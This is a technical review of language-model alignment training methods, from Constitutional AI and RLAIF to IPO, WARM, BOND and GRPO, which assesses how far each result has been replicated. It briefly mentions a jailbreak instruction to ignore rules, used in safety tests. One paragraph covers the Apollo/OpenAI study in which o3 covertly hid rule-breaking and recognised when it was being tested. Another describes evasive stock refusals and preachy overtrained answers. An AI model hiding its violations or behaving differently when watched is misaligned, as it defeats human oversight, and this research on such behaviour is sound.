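Crowd workers conversed with 24 snapshots of Anthropic's models and compared their responses. They judged the Constitutional AI models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues reported that the new models were almost never evasive, whereas the earlier assistant often replied to sensitive questions with a stock refusal.

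The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. Anthropic had collected them under instructions that did not address evasiveness, so they probably rewarded stock refusals. For the new tests, it told workers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The human-feedback model was therefore trained and tested under different standards, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge probably lowered its score. A fairer test would have used human labels collected under the new instructions. Still, AI feedback has the advantage that a developer who changes the standard can relabel everything without hiring anyone.

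Training could also over-optimise against the AI-labelled reward. Overtrained models scolded users or ended their answers to most hostile prompts with reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Other results make it less clear how much the written principles contributed. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models' revisions were about as harmless without them. Using more principles did not raise the revisions' harmlessness scores either. The 52B model may already have had a workable notion of harm and needed only a request to apply it. However, when Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles, they kept the subject the same. They also noticed better answers after rewriting some principles to discourage preachiness, so the wording had some influence, though nobody measured how much.

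Anthropic released its principles, prompts, evaluation questions and sample responses, but not the AI-labelled comparisons. Outsiders can therefore give the same instructions to another model, but cannot check the labels Anthropic's model produced.

### Two versions with small open models

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes an open version of Anthropic's method built on Mistral 7B. The instruction-tuned Mistral model answered prompts from Anthropic's released harmlessness data, then criticised and revised its answers using Anthropic's principles. Hugging Face fine-tuned the base Mistral model on the revised answers and a general chat dataset, then trained it with DPO instead of PPO.

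The larger departure is that Hugging Face didn't use an AI judge to compare responses. It paired each revision with the original answer and always labelled the revision as better. This saves a step, but any revision that fails to remove the harm is labelled wrongly, and Hugging Face found that the critic sometimes missed harmful content. According to the model card, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, the released model's DPO data also included UltraFeedback, a general set of AI-labelled preferences unrelated to the constitution. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, an individual's project on the forum LessWrong, copied Hugging Face's pairing of revisions with original answers. NVIDIA has also published code for the critique-and-revision stage.

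Hugging Face tested safety on ten prompts. The model with constitutional training avoided harmful content on all ten, compared with five for a baseline without it. With a jailbreak instruction to ignore their rules, the models scored five and one. Ten prompts are too few for precise figures, since a model that is safe 75 per cent of the time would get a perfect score in about one test out of 18. More importantly, the model that had only supervised training scored the same as the one that also had DPO, with and without the jailbreak, so the test gives no evidence that DPO made the model safer.

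Hugging Face measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of ten. Adding constitutional data to the supervised stage raised the score from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face attributes the rise mainly to the use of the instruction-tuned Mistral, already a strong assistant, to write the revisions.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) kept closer to Anthropic's second stage. Llama 3 8B wrote and revised its own answers, and the fine-tuned model then gave two responses to each prompt. GPT-4o chose between them using Anthropic's principles. Zhang trained on 5,000 of these pairs with DPO.

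| | Anthropic, 2022 | Hugging Face | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Anthropic's own, up to 52B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| Responses in each pair | Two from the fine-tuned model | Revision and original | Two from the fine-tuned model |
| How the label arose | Anthropic's model applied a principle | The revision always won | GPT-4o applied a principle |
| Training on the pairs | Preference model and PPO | DPO | DPO |
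| Change in harmlessness | Better than with human labels | 10 of 10 safe, against 5 of 10 | Attack success fell from 71% to 42% |
| Change in helpfulness | Little cost | 6.25 to 6.38 after the supervised stage | 6.05 to 5.46 |

The attack success rates come from HeX-PHI, a public set of harmful requests, although the paper's abstract names MT-Bench by mistake. Zhang attributes the drop in helpfulness to refusals of toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists mostly of ordinary requests. The score also fell more for second answers (1.0) than for first answers (0.2), which suggests that something went wrong as conversations continued.

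A likely explanation is the collapse named in the paper's title. The final model sometimes repeated cheerful closing sentences over and over, and a first answer that ended this way would clutter the context for the second. Zhang found repeated emojis in the revised answers and concluded that the model had learned to repeat itself from them. Zhang also concluded that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but tested only one size. Hugging Face used a 7B model for its revisions and found no comparable loss of helpfulness, so size alone is a poor explanation.

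*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a follow-up course project by Zhang, used GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis and repeated sentences from the data. Zhang calls the new model free of collapse because the loss fell smoothly and the entropy, a measure of variety in the model's predictions, declined only slightly. But both were measured during training on fixed pairs, so they don't show whether the finished model gets stuck repeating itself when it generates text. Zhang had built tests for this but not yet run them, and the emoji explanation remains plausible but untested.

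These attempts support the claim that constitutional training makes models less harmful, which counts as "finding replicated" on small tests. Their results differ on how much it reduces helpfulness. Neither attempt compared AI labels with human labels, the subject of Anthropic's more surprising claim.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained policies from the smallest version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time. They trained one reward model on the human labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had released, and another on labels that the largest PaLM 2 gave to the same datasets. They showed the labeller each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the two results, because language models tend to favour a response for its position. They used a version of REINFORCE for reinforcement learning,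 and people judged the outcome.

| Task and measure | Supervised model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the supervised model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the supervised model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to the human-feedback policy 50 per cent of the time on summaries and 52 per cent on helpful dialogue. The lack of a significant difference suggests that any gap is small, though it doesn't prove that the two policies are equal. Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

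The harmlessness result supports Anthropic's claim about AI harmlessness labels and came from another laboratory with a different model, so the claim counts as "finding replicated". Google's exact percentages, however, depend on PaLM 2 models that outsiders could never retrain. Even with the best prompt, PaLM 2's labels matched those of Anthropic's workers on only 72 per cent of harmlessness pairs. If every mismatch had been an error in PaLM 2's labels, the policy trained on them should have been worse than the one trained on human labels, yet new human judges rated it safer. Some of the mismatch must therefore have come from noise in the human labels or from a difference in standards.

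Using a less accurate labeller made little difference to the trained policies. On summaries, labels from the largest PaLM 2 model matched human preferences 78 per cent of the time, and those from the smallest 63 per cent. Policies trained on the smallest model's labels still beat the supervised model 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the largest, and Lee and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause of that gap. Agreement with people is an incomplete measure of a labeller's quality because it does not separate random errors, which partly cancel out over thousands of labels, from a consistent bias, which does not cancel out.

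Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model altogether. The labeller gave each new response a mark from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average mark, weighted by the probability of each:

s(x, y) = Σ i · P(i | x, y), summed over i = 1 to 10

A response with a 70 per cent chance of an 8 and a 30 per cent chance of a 6 scores 7.4, which the code rescales to between −1 and 1. Because the labeller reads the policy's current responses, there is no reward model to go out of date. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the ordinary method 60 per cent of the time when both used the smallest PaLM 2 as labeller. This version needs a call to the labeller for every response, and the policy can exploit the labeller's weaknesses directly.

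### Gains that copying could have produced

A model may improve after AI feedback only because the examples it was first fine-tuned on were poor. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out that open projects often fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. They asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning answers too.

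They trained several open models on the same prompts in different ways. One method fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then used DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. Another fine-tuned it on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. AI feedback usually added more than ten points to the win rate of models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model, and following it with DPO on GPT-4's preferences brought no significant gain. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

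The design favoured AI feedback because the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results, and this makes the finding more convincing. The finding applies well to the open constitutional projects. Zhang's judge, GPT-4o, was far stronger than the 8B model it judged, and Hugging Face's chat dataset came largely from GPT-3.5.

Imitation of a stronger model explains Anthropic's results less well, because Anthropic had no stronger assistant to imitate. It also cannot explain one of Google's results. On helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same PaLM 2 checkpoint as both labeller and starting policy, and people still preferred the trained policy 66 per cent of the time. The explanation is more plausible for Google's summarisation results, because the supervised model had learned from Reddit users' summaries. Fine-tuning on summaries by the largest PaLM 2 might have matched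 AI feedback, but the paper does not report that comparison.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a language model can write an answer about as easily as it can judge two. Their tests also covered only general instructions and used only DPO on a fixed set of pairs. They show that a paper on AI feedback needs a supervised baseline trained on the labeller's own answers, and most of the results above lack one.

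### OpenAI's rules as reward and as reading matter

OpenAI took the idea of written rules in two other directions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI developed the rubric classifiers that had supplied part of GPT-4's reward. A grader model estimates whether short statements are true of a response, for example that it apologises or that it lectures the user. The total reward adds these estimates to the ordinary score:

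R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

Here φᵢ is the estimated probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. OpenAI fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked example responses as its rules required. Suppose the reward model gives a polite refusal 1.0 and a preachy one 1.2. With a weight of −0.5 on lecturing, the preachy refusal falls to 0.7, below the polite one. Constitutional AI, by contrast, blends its principles into a single preference model, so nobody can adjust one rule without retraining.

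OpenAI reported 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. It published some code and data but kept the policies and the reward model internal. No outside test of the comparison is known, so the result is classed as "laboratory report only". Lambert describes how other developers now use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to questions without checkable answers. This shows that the idea is useful, but it doesn't test OpenAI's figures on refusals.

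*Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety policies. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant policy, and reasons about how the policy applies. A judge model that is also given the policy selects the best examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes on the reasoning and answers, so the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge scores the answers without seeing the reasoning.

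Researchers outside OpenAI have tested parts of its method. In 2025, Zijun Wang and colleagues built STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies. Fine-tuning open reasoning models on it improved their average safety scores by 40 per cent and lowered their reasoning scores by about 1 per cent. This supports the supervised half of the method, which can count as "finding replicated", but does not test the reinforcement learning.

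Apollo Research and OpenAI examined deliberative alignment in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). After OpenAI trained o3 on rules against deception, the model's rate of covert actions, such as hiding that it had broken a rule, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a wide range of tests. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain some of the fall. Apollo's involvement makes the measurements more credible, but Apollo could not rerun the training because OpenAI supplied the models.

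### Training a character

Anthropic has extended Constitutional AI from avoiding harm to shaping Claude's personality. According to a June 2024 post, Claude wrote user messages relevant to a trait such as curiosity, wrote several answers to each with the trait in mind, and ranked its own answers. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. It has not published code, data or measurements of the effect.

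Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open counterpart to Anthropic's method in *Open Character Training*. One co-author works at Anthropic, but the paper says the company has not disclosed its full method. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. Each persona had a constitution of about ten first-person statements.

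The preference pairs were made differently from Anthropic's. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered in character with the constitution in its prompt, and the small model answered normally. DPO always treated the larger model's answer as preferred, so this stage trains the small model to imitate a stronger one, much as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team fine-tuned it on those.

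The second stage made the personas more persistent. Maiya and colleagues began conversations with an ordinary answer from the original model, had the trained model continue, and used a classifier to identify the persona. The classifier's F1 score, which balances missed and false identifications, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after both stages for Llama, and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen.

The paper's claim that character training does not reduce general ability is too strong. With a persona devoted to human flourishing, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9, a drop several times the margin of error. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose from 59.5 to 70.2. Llama with the same persona lost about 3 points on three of the five tests. Maiya and colleagues also relied on AI judges, which they acknowledge as a weakness, and GLM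 4.5 Air, the teacher model, was also the judge in some tests. Anthropic's character training remains "reimplemented only" because there is no published result for the open version to match.

### How Claude's constitution enters training

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It explains at length how Claude should behave and why, whereas the 2022 principles were short instructions for criticising, revising or comparing answers. Anyone may reuse the new document.

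Anthropic's announcement says that the company uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses it to produce training data, which consists of material that helps a model learn the document, conversations to which it is relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. The constitution lists three kinds of training after pretraining. Anthropic trains the model to predict synthetic documents, including stories about Claude, and to imitate an AI that behaves well in conversations and tasks. It also uses reinforcement learning, both to improve the model's performance and to reinforce the intended character.

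The rankings are the part most similar to the 2022 recipe, because Anthropic could use them to train a preference model in the same way. In its account, Anthropic does not specify whether it does so, how many rankings there are, or how heavily it weights the resulting reward relative to rewards for completing tasks. It also does not specify how much of the effect comes from synthetic documents, which involve no reward. An outsider who applied the 2022 method to the 2026 text would therefore be testing a guess about how Anthropic combines these parts.

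Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living constitutions* that RLHF leaves a model's values implicit in a mass of preference data, whereas people can read, cite and dispute a constitution. They therefore treat the document, rather than the training, as the thing to govern. But they assume, without examining the question, that training can make a model follow such a document.

Outsiders can only partly test that assumption for Claude. They can compare Claude's behaviour with its constitution, or train an open model on the same text and see whether that model's behaviour shifts as intended. Finding out how much of Claude's behaviour comes from the constitution would require training Claude with and without it, which only Anthropic can do.

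## DeepMind's recipes, from Sparrow to Gemma

DeepMind described its chatbot Sparrow three months before Anthropic published Constitutional AI. Sparrow also learned from written rules, but people rather than a model judged whether it had broken them. DeepMind's researchers later published several new training methods, and Google named some of them in its reports on Gemma.

### Sparrow's two rewards

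To build Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues started with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and wrote 23 short rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. Sparrow could search Google and show a passage as evidence. Paid raters chose the best of several ways to continue a conversation. They also tried to make Sparrow break one particular rule, then reported whether it had.

DeepMind trained preference reward models on the choices and a separate rule model on the reports. The rule model estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule. The training reward was the preference score plus the average rule score, with small programmed rewards for valid and concise answers. Because the preference and rule scores have different ranges, DeepMind subtracted a running mean from each and divided by a running standard deviation before adding them.

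Because of that step, the penalty for breaking a rule changed during training. One certain violation lowers the average over 23 rules by 0.043. If the average typically varies by 0.05, the violation reduces the reward by about 0.9 points. If the policy learns to follow the rules and the variation shrinks to 0.01, the violation reduces it by 4.3 points. An outsider who knows the formula still can't tell how heavily the rules counted at any point in DeepMind's run.

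In use, Sparrow wrote eight candidate answers, four of them with evidence, and returned the one with the highest value of

σ( r − r̄ ) · ( p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ )^(1/n)

Here r is the preference score, r̄ its average on held-out data, and pᵢ the probability that the answer follows rule i. The geometric mean of the probabilities penalizes a single likely violation more than an ordinary average would. If 22 rules have a probability of 1 and one has a probability of 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.905 and the ordinary average is 0.961.

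DeepMind updated the policy with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which it describes as equivalent to REINFORCE with a baseline. The baseline is a value function's prediction of the reward. DeepMind also tried V-MPO, which takes more compute, and saw no significant improvement. A KL penalty kept the policy from collapsing onto one high-reward answer.

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. Sparrow did worse on rules with less training data, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Training on preferences alone made violations more common, a conflict similar to the one Anthropic had reported between helpfulness and harmlessness.

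DeepMind's other main figure is that evidence supported 78 per cent of the factual answers from the best Sparrow system. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to explain this result. The figure was 68 per cent when the trained policy chose between only two candidates, and 70 per cent for the original Chinchilla with a prompt and optional search. Picking from more candidates probably helped more than reinforcement learning did.

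Nobody outside DeepMind appears to have rebuilt Sparrow, and nobody could match it without Chinchilla's weights or the raters' data. Meta's Llama 2 later used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so the general design works elsewhere. Both percentages, however, remain "laboratory report only".

### IPO's fixed target

In 2023 Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at DeepMind introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an answer to a weakness in DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs. They wrote a general objective that covers both:

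maximise E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that people prefer the policy's response y to a competing response y′, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The function Ψ converts that probability into a reward. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), choosing Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ) gives the same optimum as DPO if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

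That function has no ceiling. It is 2.2 at a preference of 90 per cent, 4.6 at 99 per cent and 6.9 at 99.9 per cent. Most datasets contain one label per pair, so the observed preference is always 100 per cent and the reward is infinite, which outweighs any KL penalty. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead, which never exceeds 1. Its loss for one pair is

( h − 1/(2τ) )², where h = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

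DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap h grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap. With τ = 0.1, this gap is 5 nats, which means training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 148.

A fixed target has drawbacks too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly. If the rejected response's log-probability is 8 nats higher than the preferred one's under the reference model, a target shift of 5 nats still leaves it 3 nats higher. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. A policy can reach the same target by making the preferred response 2 nats less likely and the rejected one 7 nats less likely, which moves both away from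 the reference model.

Azar's team tested IPO on bandits, toy problems in which the policy picks one of a few fixed options. DPO overfitted on these problems and IPO did not. The team did not train a language model, so outsiders had no published language-model results to check their code against.

### Summing or averaging

Hugging Face added IPO to TRL, and in January 2024 it compared IPO with DPO and with KTO, a method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each response. It trained two 7B models with β (its name for τ) between 0.01 and 0.9 and scored them on MT-Bench. In the first version of the results, IPO scored lower than DPO.

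Hugging Face then consulted the IPO researchers and learned that TRL's IPO loss summed the log-probabilities of a response's tokens when it should have averaged them. After fixing the code and rerunning the experiments, Hugging Face reported that IPO performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO on paired preferences.

The mistake is easy to understand, because TRL had followed the formula literally. In the formula, log π(y | x) is a sum over the response's tokens, with no averaging. In a bandit, each response is a single choice, so the sum and the average are equal. The choice between them matters only when someone applies the method to text, which the IPO paper had not done.

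For text the difference is large. Take two responses of 100 tokens and a β of 0.1. With sums, the loss asks for a gap of 5 nats over the whole response, or 0.05 per token. With averages, it asks for 5 nats per token, or 500 in total. More generally, for two responses of equal length L,

( h/L − 1/(2β) )² = (1/L²) · ( h − L/(2β) )²

so averaging has the same optimum as summing with β divided by L. For responses of 100 tokens, Hugging Face's range of 0.01 to 0.9 with averages corresponds to 0.0001 to 0.009 with sums. Its first search went no lower than 0.01, just above that range, so some of IPO's poor showing may have come from never trying a small enough β. Averaging also prevents long responses from dominating the gap, which a smaller β alone would not do.

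At β = 0.01, the corrected loss has a target gap of 50 nats per token, far more than a short fine-tuning run normally produces, so training may never reach it. While the gap is far below the target, the squared loss pushes all pairs apart with nearly the same force, and the fixed stopping point that motivated IPO has no effect. Hugging Face's result shows that the corrected loss trains a good chat model, but it is only a weak test of the claim about overfitting.

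Published formulas also differ in scale. The loss in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* is ( β·h − ½ )², which has the same minimum but is multiplied by β². With β = 0.1, its gradients are 100 times smaller. Adam cancels most of that difference, but gradient clipping or a second loss term would restore it.

The correction took time to reach users. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*, a guide from a data-labelling company, told readers to use TRL's development branch for IPO because of "a discrepancy", probably this one. Anyone who installed the ordinary release at the time would have trained with a different objective that was also called IPO. IPO is now an option in TRL's DPO trainer, and Mintlify's *dpo trainer*, a copy of the documentation, says it "avoids logit overfit".

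### Nash-MD and preferences that go in circles

A reward model gives each response one score, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced it with a preference model that reads two responses and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. They then looked for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

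π* = argmax over π of [ min over π′ of P( π ≻ π′ ) ]

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, and no other policy wins against it more than half the time.

They give an example with three responses and three types of people. Type 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the equilibrium policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 per cent. A reward model scores response 1 slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises reward always gives response 1.

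The example exaggerates the problem for real recipes because it has no KL penalty. The scores in this population differ by only a few hundredths of a point. If the reference model were equally likely to give any of the three responses, the reward-trained policy would give response 1 about 45 per cent of the time with β = 0.1 and over 80 per cent of the time with β = 0.02. The problem is therefore more serious for recipes with a weak penalty.

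In Nash-MD, the training method, the current policy generates one response, an opponent generates another, and the preference model's estimate is the reward. The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current and initial policies, so training doesn't require storing past versions. Munos and colleagues proved that the method converges to the equilibrium of a regularised game when the policy is a table of probabilities, but the proof does not cover neural networks. To test the method on neural networks, they trained models on Reddit summaries and used PaLM 2 Large to compare them with one another and with an RLHF baseline.

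Later DeepMind work showed that running IPO on fresh responses from the current policy approximates the same kind of equilibrium, through a special case of Nash-MD in which the policy plays against itself.

### Averaging the weights

WARM, short for weight-averaged reward models, addresses the memory cost of ensembles. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, using different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints. They then averaged the weights into one model:

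φ = (1/M) · Σ φᵢ, summed over the M reward models

Weight averaging works here because the models share their pretraining, which keeps their weights close enough that the points between them also give working models. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

Averaging weights should also reduce the influence of features that only some runs happen to learn. In a simplified two-layer model, a feature that each run learns with probability p has weight p in an ordinary ensemble and p² in the averaged model. Averaging therefore reduces the weight of a feature learned by nine runs in ten from 0.9 to 0.81, and that of a feature learned by two in ten from 0.2 to 0.04. Consistent with this, when Ramé and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, the averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did.

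In the main result, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model on Reddit summaries. The judge was a large PaLM model that had also labelled the training pairs. The test therefore shows that WARM recovered this labeller's preferences better, which is good evidence about over-optimisation but little evidence about what human readers prefer. Averaging two reward models raised accuracy on summaries from other policies by less than a percentage point. The much larger gain in win rate fits the earlier evidence that accuracy poorly predicts how a reward model behaves under optimisation.

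WARM also beat an ensemble of two reward models. That ensemble averaged the models' scores, which was the weakest of the rules Coste and colleagues had tried, so it is unclear whether WARM would beat an ensemble that combines scores more cautiously. Using ten reward models in WARM instead of six delayed the collapse in quality but did not raise the peak.

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, extended the idea to policies, with averaging at three points. First, the KL penalty pulls the policy towards a running average of its own weights instead of the frozen SFT model:

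θ_avg ← (1 − μ) · θ_avg + μ · θ, with μ = 0.01

At that value, half of the average comes from the last 69 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but no longer how far it goes.

The second step merges policies from separate runs. If two runs changed the weights by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, a plain average would shrink the change to 71 per cent of its size. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which keeps the full size. Finally, WARP moves the merged policy part of the way back towards its starting point, which helps limit the total change. The result can serve as the starting point for another round.

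Ramé and colleagues report that their method earns higher rewards than ordinary training at the same KL, and that the resulting Gemma models beat other open models. They acknowledge that each round needs several reinforcement-learning runs. Someone with the same total compute could instead search for better settings for a single run, so a fair outside test would have to give both approaches equal compute.

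### Teaching a policy to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n gives good responses but costs n times as much to run. BOND, or best-of-n distillation, trains a policy to produce in one attempt what best-of-n would have chosen. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, show that when no two responses tie, best-of-n is the exact solution of a penalised reward problem with

reward = log u(y), and β = 1/(n − 1)

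where u(y) is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. The reward is −0.11 for a response at the 90th percentile, −0.69 at the median and −4.6 at the first percentile, so it mostly teaches the policy to avoid bad responses. For n = 16, β is 0.067.

This reward depends only on rank, so doubling every score or adding 10 to it has no effect. A team copying the recipe therefore does not need to know the original reward model's scale or zero point, as it would with ordinary RLHF.

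BOND trains on a mixture of two divergences. One trains the policy to imitate the samples that best-of-n selects, and the other gives a policy-gradient update with the reward above. To avoid drawing many samples, the full method repeatedly distils best-of-2. The best of two responses from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten rounds reach best-of-1,024.

In tests on news summaries, the repeated version kept improving after versions with n fixed at 4, 8 and 16 had levelled off, and it reached about the same reward at a given KL. The tests measured the same reward that training optimised, so they couldn't detect over-optimisation. Sessa and colleagues present the lack of a fixed n as an advantage, but someone still has to decide when to stop training. On Gemma models, they report a better trade-off between reward and KL than standard reinforcement learning gave.

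In one sentence, the paper gives the practical reward as the estimated share, although the derivation requires the log of that share. The share ranges from 0 to 1, so using it directly hardly punishes the worst responses. With the log, a response worse than all 16 samples used for the estimate gets a reward of minus infinity, because its share is zero. The code therefore needs a lower limit, and that limit determines how strongly training avoids the worst responses.

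In *Faster WIND* (2024), Yang, Mei and colleagues call repeated BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" and propose a more efficient method. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, so their assessment is only partly independent. Lin Gui and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Afra Amini and colleagues at ETH Zürich also published good results from distilling best-of-n in 2024. Their results support the basic idea, but they used other algorithms.

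| Method | Outside code | Outside test | Status of the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Option in TRL's DPO trainer | Comparison with DPO, but not of overfitting | Reimplemented only |
| Nash-MD | Trainer in TRL | None found for the summarisation results | Reimplemented only |
| WARM | General tools for averaging weights | None found | Reimplemented only |
| WARP | Merging tools cover the last two steps | None found for the full procedure | Laboratory report only |
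| BOND | Related methods | Gui's and Amini's teams tested the basic idea | Finding replicated for the idea; laboratory report only for Gemma |

### What the Gemma reports disclose

The first Gemma report, from early 2024, describes a familiar recipe in which Google trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on human preference pairs and optimised the policy with a variant of REINFORCE and a KL penalty towards the SFT model. About six weeks later, Google credited the improvements in Gemma 1.1 to "a novel RLHF method" that it did not describe. The Gemma 2 report says only that its algorithm was similar to Gemma 1.1's, so readers have no account of either. It does say that the reward model was about ten times larger than the policy, and that Google averaged models from runs with different settings, for which it cites WARP.

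The Gemma 3 report of March 2025 names more parts of the recipe. Google distilled the model from a larger teacher, then applied reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP. The rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from running code, and from checking answers to mathematics problems. The report does not specify what the improvements were, how many models Google averaged, or how much each reward counted. It still reveals more about the update rule than the report on Gemini 2.5, Google's flagship at the time, which does not name the algorithm.

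Anyone can download Gemma 3, test how it behaves and measure its KL divergence from the pretrained version, which Google also released. But that divergence reflects both imitation of the teacher and reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell from the weights which runs Google averaged, since many different sets of models have the same average. They could apply BOND, WARM and WARP to the pretrained model with an open reward model, leaving out one method at a time, to see whether the methods help in general. Google would have to publish the same comparison for its own teacher, rewards and data to show how much they contributed to Gemma 3.

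## How much an unstated training choice can change a result

Google's report on Gemma 3 names its reinforcement-learning methods but not their settings, and the reports on GPT, Claude and Gemini leave out even more. The best way to learn how much such omissions matter is to vary one choice while holding most others fixed. Much of the recent evidence of this kind comes from open models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. It shows how large the effects can be, but not how large they are inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose models are bigger and whose rewards come partly from human preferences.

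### One division in GRPO

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and the group's average reward replaces PPO's value function as the baseline. Every token in response i has the same advantage:

Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G) ) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Training then maximises PPO's clipped term, averaged first over the tokens of each response and then over the responses:

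(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) · Σₜ min( qᵢₜ · Aᵢ , clip(qᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ )

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and qᵢₜ is the probability ratio for its token t. The original method also subtracts a KL penalty in the loss.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a maths problem, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, dividing by |yᵢ| gives each token in the shorter answer ten times the weight of each token in the longer one. The table leaves out the factor 1/G, which is the same for every response.

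| What the code divides by | Weight per token, 100-token answer | Weight per token, 1,000-token answer | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer's own length (GRPO) | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 and −1 |
| A constant, here 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.1 and −1 |
| All tokens in the two answers together (DAPO) | −0.0009 | −0.0009 | −0.09 and −0.91 |

Under GRPO's convention, a longer wrong answer can receive a smaller penalty per token, while a shorter right answer gets a stronger push per token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) called this a bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant instead of the response's length. It argues that a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of the expected reward gives every token the full advantage, however long the response is. DAPO, another variant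 from 2025, also weights tokens equally, but the weight depends on how long the other responses are.

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. If four of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and dividing by it doubles every advantage. If seven are right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and every advantage triples.

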